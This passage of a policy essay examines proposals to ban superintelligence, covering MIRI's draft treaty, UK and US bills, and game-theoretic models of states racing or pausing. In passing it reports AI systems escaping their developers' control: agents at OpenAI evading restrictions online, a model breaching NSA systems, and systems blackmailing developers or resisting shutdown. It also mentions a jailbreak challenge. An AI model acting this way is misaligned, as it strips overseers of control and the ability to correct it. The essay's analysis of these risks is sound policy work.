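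Moral stigma also restrained governments better when the temptation was brief. Churchill wanted to use gas in the summer of 1944, met opposition, and within a year no longer needed it. Finland's leaders, by contrast, expect to live beside a hostile Russia for decades. It also helped that the rule against gas was simple. If governments had followed the experts' advice in 1922 and banned gas only against civilians, every army would have trained with it, and no one could have been sure when an enemy had broken the rule.

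The Chemical Weapons Convention shows what the two motives could achieve together when the countries that owned a weapon took part. The United States and Russia had by far the largest stocks, and both helped to write the treaty. By then neither thought it needed chemical weapons to deter the other, and both wanted to keep them from smaller countries. Their negotiators didn't trust stigma alone to enforce the ban, so both countries agreed to declare their stocks, destroy them in front of international inspectors, and let those inspectors into chemical factories. All but four countries have joined. Inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that the United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, had destroyed it.

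## What reasons do today's proposals for a superintelligence ban give?

Campaigners against superintelligence want to ban something that nobody has built yet, as did the delegates who banned gas shells in 1899. They can't point to its victims, so they argue mainly from scientists' warnings and from the behaviour of today's AI systems. Their main texts, dated October 2025 to September 2026, are a public statement, a draft treaty, several articles, and bills in the American Congress and the British Parliament.

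### The statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which they would lift only when there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The introduction lists their worries, including economic obsolescence, the loss of freedom, dignity and control, threats to national security, and human extinction.

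The demand for scientific consensus is self-protective, since it would end the ban when the danger ended. The demand for public support goes further, because it would keep the ban in place until the public agreed to lift it. A government that wanted only to keep its people safe would have no reason to wait for that once scientists agreed that the danger had passed. The second demand therefore implies that developers should not transform everyone's life without permission, even if they can do it safely. Public support could also serve as a safety check, because voters may restrain scientists who are overconfident or have money at stake. The statement leaves open whose support would count, and a majority of Americans couldn't consent on behalf of Indians or Nigerians.

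The text was so short that people could sign it for different reasons. According to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), the text's supporters include Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

### A draft treaty against extinction

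The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published its draft treaty in November 2025. A version of the preamble appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The only harm this version mentions is "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor". It contains nothing like the Biological Weapons Convention's appeal to the conscience of mankind or the 1961 drug convention's use of the word "evil".

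MIRI fears that an AI system far more capable than people might pursue goals incompatible with human survival, and kill people deliberately or as a side effect. It fears this because developers train AI systems by adjusting billions of numerical settings rather than writing their goals by hand, and nobody understands those settings well enough to predict what a system will do in new situations. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls this risk unacceptable, and notes that governments take strict precautions against far less likely and less deadly accidents, for example in the nuclear industry. A halt would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment, misuse and war, so a government could support it without sharing MIRI's main fear.

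According to MIRI's *Summary*, Article I would forbid the parties to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. A law against the finished system alone would come too late, so other articles restrict the steps that lead to it. The parties would ban training any AI system with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and would monitor training above 10<sup>22</sup>. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the ban's limit. Anyone who owned more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in monitored facilities. The parties would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and chips. The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council that acts unanimously.

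Article XII would let the parties act against states and private groups that try to build superintelligence, including states that never joined. Given credible evidence of an attempt, the parties could restrict trade, freeze assets and refuse visas. In an emergency, or if these measures failed, they could launch cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. They would have to limit harm to others, explain their reasons publicly, and stop once the project stopped.

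Self-protection explains why MIRI goes so far. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Moral campaigners have also used force against outsiders, as when British warships burned slave ships in Brazilian harbours. But stopping one slave ship did some good even if others escaped, whereas a ban on superintelligence, if MIRI is right, fails completely if a single outsider builds it.

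### The national security case

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, presents the ban as a matter of national security in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne argues that leading AI scientists offer no such reassurance today. He adds that people control nuclear weapons, whereas a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. He thinks no state has an interest in anyone building one, because it would strip every state of its sovereignty. Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, makes the same argument and says explicitly that it applies to a state's own projects.

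Fear of losing sovereignty could also lead a country to build a superintelligence first instead of supporting a ban, because a rival that controlled one might take away its independence. Browne and Miotti's argument therefore depends on the claim that nobody could control such a system. A government that trusted its own engineers to control one would see superintelligence much as Truman and Stalin saw the bomb, as something terrible that it was safer to have.

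Some of Miotti's evidence could support either policy. He quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency, as saying that Anthropic's AI model Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. This shows how much damage a capable system could do, but a general might conclude that his country needs the best one. Examples of systems escaping their developers' control are better evidence for a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders uses several in a September 2026 announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. In one, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and worked together to evade the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

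### The British and American bills

In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill that ControlAI had drafted. Such bills rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel argued that a superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as much as the rest of the world.

The definition in ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* depends on this danger. It covers an AI system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can overcome or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Taken literally, the definition excludes a system that could overpower only foreign governments. It would suit a purely self-protective state well, but such wording is common in security laws, and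 the bill would also oblige the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for life. Developers could not use good intentions or compliance with a safety code as a defence.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the same month. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the American government. The other covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, however safe it is. People who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate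 death penalty".

Both bills also restrict AI systems that fall short of superintelligence. ControlAI's draft would require developers to take precautions against improving a system's ability to hack computers, manipulate people, acquire money or develop weapons. It would also make trying to automate AI research a crime. The American bill would ban any system with at least one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, including the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this would outlaw systems already in use, because the bill's sponsors say current models can do such research. It also criticises the bill for banning systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they have done.

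Legislators who fear an irreversible disaster have to act before the harm, because afterwards there may be nobody left to enforce the law. But a ban on early steps also forbids profitable and harmless work, which raises *g*, the gain from breaking the ban. To limit this drawback, ControlAI's draft would require the home secretary to review, at least every six months, the evidence that the required precautions are adequate and go no further than the threat warrants.

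### A few people deciding for everyone

Sanders also objects on moral grounds to leaving humanity's future to a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" and wants people throughout the world to decide it. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made a similar complaint to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026. He warned that advanced AI could pose an existential risk and that "a handful of men have almost unlimited power" over it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He wanted the countries involved in developing AI to agree on red lines, but he did not ask for a ban on superintelligence as such. He considered a system too powerful if it escaped its testing environment or blackmailed developers to avoid being turned off.

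One objection to building superintelligence is that it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives without asking them. This objection would hold even if all the danger fell on foreigners. Some people who build AI systems share it. Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

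This objection from Sanders is to a few oligarchs making the decision, not to superintelligence itself. A government could answer much of it by taking over the companies or by winning a referendum. If the world's people chose to take the risk, Sanders could still fear the result, but he could no longer complain that oligarchs had imposed it on them.

### Future generations, dignity and religion

Some supporters argue for a ban on behalf of people not yet born. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposes making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, and its full title includes later generations among those to whom regulation is owed. This is a moral reason rather than a self-protective one, unless a government counts future people among its own. Extinction would prevent future people from existing, and philosophers disagree about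 whether that can wrong anyone.

Members of the House of Lords have looked for a precedent in medical ethics. In 1984, long before anyone could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not do so. In a debate on 29 January 2026, a speaker mentioned this rule as well as treaties that almost every country has ratified (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In an earlier question, reproduced by Westminster Brief, a member asked the government to set up a commission like Warnock's on the ethics of superintelligence. The member worried that the government's AI Security Institute was studying what AI does rather than what it should do.

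Arms treaties protect countries from one another, but the 14-day rule on embryo research rests on a moral view of the embryo, not on anyone's security. If superintelligence were a similar case, building it could be wrong even if it were perfectly safe. The Lords' question did not assert this, since it asked only for an inquiry.

Religious leaders have given both moral and self-protective reasons. In *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican teaches that human dignity does not depend on a person's abilities, warns that putting a machine in God's place would be idolatry, and worries about the power of a few large companies. The document does not call for a ban on superintelligence. Its view of dignity weakens one argument for a ban, because a machine can't take away people's dignity by being more intelligent than they are, though the machine's owners could still treat people as worthless. In May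 2025 two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump supporting useful AI tools but opposing autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. They wrote as Christians, but a secular government could have given the same reason.

### When could the ban end?

A self-protective ban is no longer needed once the danger is gone, but making something safe doesn't remove the reason for banning it if it is wrong in itself. The 2025 statement combines the two ideas, because its signatories want both proof of safety and consent. Consent is a moral condition that people could one day satisfy, so a moral ban need not be permanent either.

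The restrictions in MIRI's draft are also temporary, though they might last for decades. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) quotes several of the draft's conditions for lifting them: a consensus that methods of controlling superintelligence work, strong safeguards against misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

Sanders, by contrast, proposes a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The pause would end once a new federal agency had written safety rules, but the sponsors' summary gives no condition for lifting the ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* quotes him describing superintelligence as a mind that can operate "independently beyond our control". If loss of control is part of the definition, a permanent ban could still be purely self-protective, because it would not cover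 systems that people could control. But the bill defines superintelligence more broadly, by ability alone, so it would cover those systems too. To defend permanently banning them, Sanders would have to believe that nobody could ever make them safe, that nobody could be trusted to certify their safety, or that building them was wrong for some other reason.

Some of his supporters may not want a permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill but described a ban as a positive change "for the foreseeable future". ControlAI's British draft has no expiry date either. Under that draft, the court would disregard precautions meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than to prevent its development, so developers would get little credit for learning to manage one safely.

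Lennart Finke looked for precedents in nine earlier agreements on arms and the environment, including the nuclear, biological and ozone treaties discussed above. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Some had time limits, and most let a member withdraw. The United States used a withdrawal clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted defences against nuclear missiles.

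Motive made surprisingly little difference to these withdrawal clauses. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention called germ warfare repugnant, yet a member can leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, whose supporters argued for it on humanitarian grounds, has a similar clause with twelve months' notice. Some human rights treaties do fit the idea that moral rules don't allow withdrawal. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no withdrawal clause, and when North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the UN's Human Rights Committee took the view that the rights belonged to the people, so a government could not take them away by withdrawing.

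Finke recommends that a treaty limiting AI last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and these conditions would have to address uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which a company has built a large AI data centre. Finke chose this notice period so that members could respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up.

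Under this plan, a disagreement could end the ban while the danger remained, whereas under the 2025 statement one would keep the ban in force. Governments might find it easier to sign a treaty that expires, but a government that feared extinction would want the restrictions to continue until someone had shown they were unnecessary. MIRI's draft is closer to that position. A member would have to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing, and the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. If it tried to build it anyway, they could act against it under Article XII.

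Whatever the deadline, someone has to decide when superintelligence is safe. Finke cites a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to find an input that would make an AI system give harmful answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody succeeded. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Lifting a ban after the first test would have been a mistake, and with superintelligence there might be no chance to correct it.

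Moral limits can change as well. Scientists have learned to keep embryos alive for almost 14 days, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research withdrew its blanket opposition to going past 14 days. Researchers had found more to gain from studying embryos, though the embryos were no less human than before.

### Three questions for the proposals

By the test set out at the start, extinction and the loss of sovereignty are self-protective reasons, since both would also harm the country that built the system. A mere risk of disaster is less clearly a self-protective reason, because a government that believed the risk of extinction was 10 percent might still build the system if it expected great benefits for its living citizens and gave no weight to later generations. Whether a government that wanted the ban would obey it is a separate question.

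If scientists proved superintelligence safe, only some of the other reasons for a ban would remain. Browne's security argument would no longer apply, and the ban in MIRI's draft would be close to its intended end. The 2025 statement would still require public agreement. Sanders could still object to a few companies deciding everyone's future, and the Vatican could still warn against worshipping a machine.

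Most of these reasons come from campaigners and individual legislators, and governments may have others. A government might sign MIRI's treaty because it feared extinction, because it thought the gamble unjust, or because it was losing the AI race and wanted those ahead to stop.

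## When would fear of superintelligence make it rational for a state to comply?

A government that feared extinction would seem to have a strong reason to obey a ban. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a country that seriously understood the threat would have "no incentive" to rush ahead, and that its leaders would want to join a treaty and help enforce it because they feared for their own lives. The page points out that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has never used them, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war.

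In the earlier sum, this means that *h*, the harm a state does to itself by breaking the ban, is greater than any possible *g*, its gain from doing so. If a superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, *h* would exceed *g* for any government that wanted to survive. North Korea is an awkward example because its leaders have refrained from using a nuclear weapon but evidently thought that building one made them safer, and a ban on superintelligence would prohibit building it.

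Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some government might build superintelligence if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They consider those odds far too optimistic, but a government acts on its own estimate, and many of the experts who worry about extinction put the chance at around 10 percent. So the harder case is a government that thinks superintelligence is dangerous but might also bring it great gains.

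### A model of two rival states

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to work out when such a government should hold back. In their model, two states each decide once whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, which would be ruinous for both states. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so its own system carries no such risk.

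The decision depends on four other quantities. The capability gap is one state's lead in computing power, research and wealth. The winner's advantage runs from 0, if the loser benefits just as much, to 1, if the winner gets all the benefit. The severity of catastrophe, *C*, is how bad losing control would be, compared with a safe win worth 1. Technological uncertainty determines how much a small lead affects the outcome.

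Each state has to compare racing with pausing in two cases, one where its rival pauses and one where its rival races. Suppose the states are equal, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. By the formulas in the appendix, pausing is then better against a pausing rival once *C* exceeds about 1.6, and against a racing rival once *C* exceeds about 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race (Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption). Above 8.9, both pause whatever they expect of each other (Safe Harmony). Between the two values, the states are in the trust game described earlier, in which each will pause only if it expects the other to.

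The remaining situation, Subversion, arises when one state is ahead. Suppose its lead is 0.2, on a scale where racing instead of pausing is worth 0.15. The leader would then have a 62 percent chance of winning even if it paused while its rival raced, so it pauses once *C* exceeds about 1.4. The state behind keeps racing until *C* exceeds about 3.6, because racing against a leader that pauses raises its chance of winning from about 12 percent to 38 percent. Between those values, the leader pauses while the state behind races.

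Restraint becomes easier if states have less to gain from winning. If the loser still gets 30 percent of the benefit, the thresholds for two equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. If uncertainty doubles instead, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to improve a state's chances. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited at present but grows as governments come to see losing control as worse.

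Oddly, a state that "pauses" in their model can still win. It has about an 18 percent chance against an equal rival that races, and if it wins, its system is safe. In the model, that chance is the only reason a state would ever pause while its rival races. A treaty that banned superintelligence would remove that chance, because a state that complied would have stopped trying to build one.

### A simpler example

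The effect of stopping completely is easier to see with simpler, illustrative numbers. A safe win is again worth 1, losing is worth 0, and catastrophe is worth minus *C*. A joint pause is worth 0.5 to each state, as if it left both with an even chance of winning safely later. Each racing project has a 15 percent chance of causing catastrophe, and a state that pauses while its rival races never wins.

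If the rival pauses, a state that races can expect 0.85 − 0.15*C* on average, compared with 0.5 for pausing. Pausing is better once *C* exceeds 2.33. For any level of risk *q*, the condition is

*q* × (*C* + 1) > 0.5.

The left side is the chance of catastrophe times how much worse catastrophe is than a safe win. The right side is what a state would gain by winning safely instead of sharing a pause.

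If the rival races, a state that pauses gives up the prize and still faces the danger from the rival's project, so its expected payoff is −0.15*C*. If it races too, both projects are safe 72 percent of the time, and it wins half of those races. But the chance that at least one project causes catastrophe rises to about 28 percent, so its expected payoff is about 0.36 − 0.28*C*. With unrounded figures, pausing is better only if *C* exceeds 2.83.

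With *C* between 2.33 and 2.83, the two states are in a trust game. Above 2.83, each should pause even if it is sure that the other won't. The second result holds only if a losing project can also cause catastrophe. If only the winner's project can, the total risk is 15 percent whether one state races or both do. Joining a state that is already racing then adds no danger and gives the second state an even chance of winning, so it does better to race, however large *C* is.

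| When is pausing better? | Risk of 15 percent | Risk of 5 percent | Risk of 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival pauses | *C* above 2.33 | *C* above 9 | *C* above 49 |
| The rival races, and either project can cause catastrophe | *C* above 2.83 | *C* above 9.5 | *C* above 49.5 |
| The rival races, and only the winner's project can cause catastrophe | Never | Never | Never |

Which assumption is right depends on what the first superintelligence could do. If its owners controlled it and could use it to stop every other project, the loser's mistakes would never matter. If the loser could continue its own project, that project might still go wrong. Roussel and colleagues count only the winner's risk and list this among the limitations of their model.

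### States that don't believe in the danger

Fear of superintelligence restrains a government only if it thinks catastrophe is likely enough. Suppose two governments both consider catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. One puts the risk at 15 percent and would pause, at least if its rival did, while the other puts it at 1 percent and would race. A treaty that depended on fear alone would restrain only the first government, which would then have reason to worry about the second.

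Yudkowsky and Soares propose threatening the unbelievers with force. If the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all thought their survival was at stake and said plainly that they would defend themselves, even a leader who disagreed probably wouldn't want to test them. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. In the earlier sum, such a threat raises the expected penalty, *ps*, for a state whose estimate of *h* is low. The believers would be protecting themselves, but the unbeliever would comply to avoid the penalty, as Brazil did when it gave up the slave trade.

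Coercion could work against a small country, but it is much harder to use against the United States or China because both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. They add that a government might take the risk if it could see the rival's systems improving explosively, as the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. By then it might have little time left to act. A ban therefore depends on people believing in the danger, at least in the countries that nobody can coerce.

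### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people who oppose a ban think that even states that fear superintelligence would race to build it. They see this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that two governments alarmed enough to take safety seriously would also realise that falling months behind might mean falling behind permanently. He thought an agreement wouldn't last because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting.

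The writer Hunter Ash makes a related argument, which *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and its enemy knows that it could fire back. Ash argues that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that held back could not retaliate. Ash concludes that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

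The philosophy teacher who wrote the essay replies that Ash's figure holds only if doom is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, a 10 percent risk is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. These thresholds agree with the simpler example. The essay measures payoffs from the joint pause rather than from defeat, so 99 on its scale corresponds to a *C* of 49. How much the loser loses doesn't affect the result, because a state deciding whether to cheat on a rival that has paused isn't in danger of losing.

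Ash is right, however, that a state should race if it expects its rival to, whatever the risk short of certainty. This follows from the essay's assumption that only the winner's project can cause catastrophe. If catastrophe were certain, racing against such a rival would make no difference, because everyone would die anyway. A higher estimate of the danger makes an agreement possible but doesn't remove the need for trust.

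Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the American research organisation RAND, reach a similar conclusion despite their title. They model two countries trying to build an AI system that could replace people in most intellectual work. Each can proceed at a normal pace or speed up by neglecting safety. Being first is worth *A*, being second is worth *B*, and a country that proceeds normally against a faster rival has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either country speeds up, both bear a cost *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

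(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by speeding up while the other doesn't. Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and *x* is 20 percent. The gain is 18, and any loss above that makes joint caution possible. Joint caution still isn't certain, because one country speeding up already causes the whole loss, so the other has nothing more to lose by speeding up too.

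In this model one country is certain to succeed, so the model fits an agreement to go slowly better than a ban. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China are likely to sabotage each other. The rivalry gets worse when he allows for sudden new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive attacks. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds existential risks that accumulate. The disagreement over which game the two countries are playing is therefore largely about how great the danger is and how bad catastrophe would be compared with defeat.

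### How much assurance is enough?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons to fear the race. Advocates of an American project assume that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them. A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it succeeded. A system that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and it would probably have improved too fast for them to learn how to control it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government.

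Two of these dangers, a war with China and a coup at home, don't depend on a machine turning against anyone. A government that dismissed talk of extinction could still fear them, so it might support a ban for more familiar self-protective reasons. But a war is a penalty that other states impose, not a harm that the technology itself causes, so the threat of war deters only while those states are willing to fight.

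Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state races despite fearing extinction. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. The United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, so it races to face a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome instead of a 20 percent chance. In the simpler example, this government's *C* would be 0, since it thinks nothing could be worse than losing. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than red. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of the first atomic test, saying it would be better to accept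 Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

In this example, a treaty would have to persuade the American government that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 percent. If inspections did that, the government would prefer to wait, even if its views on China and extinction stayed the same.

A state can rationally comply without being certain that its rival will. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration of a trust game, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table seems to reverse these two numbers, which would make restraint best whatever the other side did.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

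The simpler example supports this even if only the winner's project can cause catastrophe, which is the assumption least favourable to restraint. At a 15 percent risk, a state with a *C* of 10 should pause if it sees more than a 27 percent chance that its rival will pause. With a *C* of 100, the threshold falls below 3 percent. Great fear can't make it sensible to pause when the rival is sure to race, but it makes a state willing to pause on much weaker evidence that the rival will too.

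The required evidence might be available. Inspection is usually risky because whatever reassures a rival may also expose military secrets, as the Baruch Plan showed. Katzke and Futerman cite research suggesting that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military use from its civilian one, and when the technology isn't embedded in the rest of the armed forces and the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. A project to build superintelligence might meet both, because with current methods it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and a state could keep those centres apart from the computers its armed forces rely on.

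This advantage may not last. If developers learned to spread training over many small sites or to do it with much less computing power, a project would be easier to hide. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research into more efficient training partly for this reason.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that rational governments would hardly need enforcement, since none would want to build a superintelligence if it trusted the others even a little. For this to work, each government must know that the others are also afraid, and know that the others know it, which Abraham and colleagues call common knowledge. Soviet officials who signed the ban on biological weapons doubted American sincerity and expected the weapons to be useful, so the treaty failed to restrain them. Observing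 data centres would do much more to reduce doubts about a rival's actions than about its beliefs.

### Leaders, companies and other countries

These models treat a state as one person with settled preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that political parties and officials within each country also act strategically toward one another. A policy that would prevent a later catastrophe may lose leaders an election now, so they may be tempted to leave the danger to their successors, as leaders have with nuclear weapons.

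Victory and catastrophe would both arrive with the same machine, so a leader who cares little about the future may discount them equally and be left with the same choice. Impatience favours racing when the race produces profits and weapons along the way. When Abraham and colleagues let their two countries choose again in each round until one succeeds, joint caution becomes harder to sustain if speeding up brings greater rewards in the meantime. Today's AI systems already bring in money and military power, so a leader can get much of the reward for racing years before the worst danger arrives. Old age might also matter. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might see a long delay as a death sentence.

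Companies' own interests don't always favour a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that care only about profit. Each can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. Once the leading firm is ahead of safety research, each further step ahead raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits for that research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels either pattern can last, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

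Restraint is harder to sustain in this model if firms discount future profits heavily, or if they can hide their progress long enough to build a lead before the rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But the firms in the model restrain themselves only to protect their own profits, and a disaster would do far more harm to everyone else than to the firms. A firm may therefore accept risks that its government would refuse if it counted its citizens' lives.

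Firms can also influence what governments expect. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They report research that traces the story of a race almost entirely to people and organisations connected with the United States, and finds that much of the lobbying came from the technology industry. In a trust game, such a story could start the race it describes, because each government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. It would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would race anyway.

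More countries would make an agreement harder to keep. Suppose five equal states pause together and each values the pause at 0.2, an equal share of the prize. With a 15 percent risk, *C* must exceed 4.33 for none of them to be tempted to race alone, compared with 2.33 for two states. Roussel and colleagues also expect additional players to leave less room for a moratorium. They justify modeling only two states by arguing that very few countries have the computing power and talent to compete. Until that changes, an agreement between the United States and China would address most of the problem.

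The value a government places on a joint pause matters as much as the number of states, so two governments that agree about the danger could still disagree about whether to sign. A government that is content with the world as it is and values the pause at 0.8 should hold back alongside its rival once *C* exceeds 0.33. One that expects to decline without a breakthrough might value the pause at only 0.2 and need a *C* above 4.33, even with a single rival.

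Nobody can measure the risk. Roussel and colleagues support their 15 percent with surveys of AI researchers, but the results vary widely. Median estimates of the chance of extinction are often around 5 percent, while respondents to an earlier survey put the total chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. The model also assumes that the risk falls to zero when a state takes every precaution, which no survey supports. The 15 percent is best read as an example. The broader result, that a joint pause is worth keeping if the product of risk and cost is large enough, doesn't depend on it.

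A government's estimate of the risk would also change while a ban was in force. If safety research led it to lower that estimate from 15 percent to 5, the *C* needed to keep it from racing against a pausing rival would rise from 2.33 to 9. A state that had been afraid enough to comply might then decide to race, even though it still saw a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

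## Do governments believe in the danger enough to bind themselves?

By early December 2026, no government had given up the right to build superintelligence. Many had said that people must stay in control of AI, but a government loses nothing by saying so. The sacrifices it is willing to make are better evidence of what it believes, as they were for the slave trade. A government has a reason to hold back if it expects to lose control of its own system, but a reason to hurry if it expects a rival to build and control one.

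### American promises and American chips

President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In February 2026 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance at a summit in India, in favour of what the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls "real AI sovereignty". Trump opposed global rules again in November, at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

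Trump's main safety measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the accord is not specifically about superintelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a deliberately light, one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment but no legal penalty. He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). On 3 December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

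The companies have thus accepted some duties, but the government has accepted none. Its arrangement for reviewing the most advanced models, which supports an executive order of 2 June, is also voluntary. The arrangement was still unpublished in September, when the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it.

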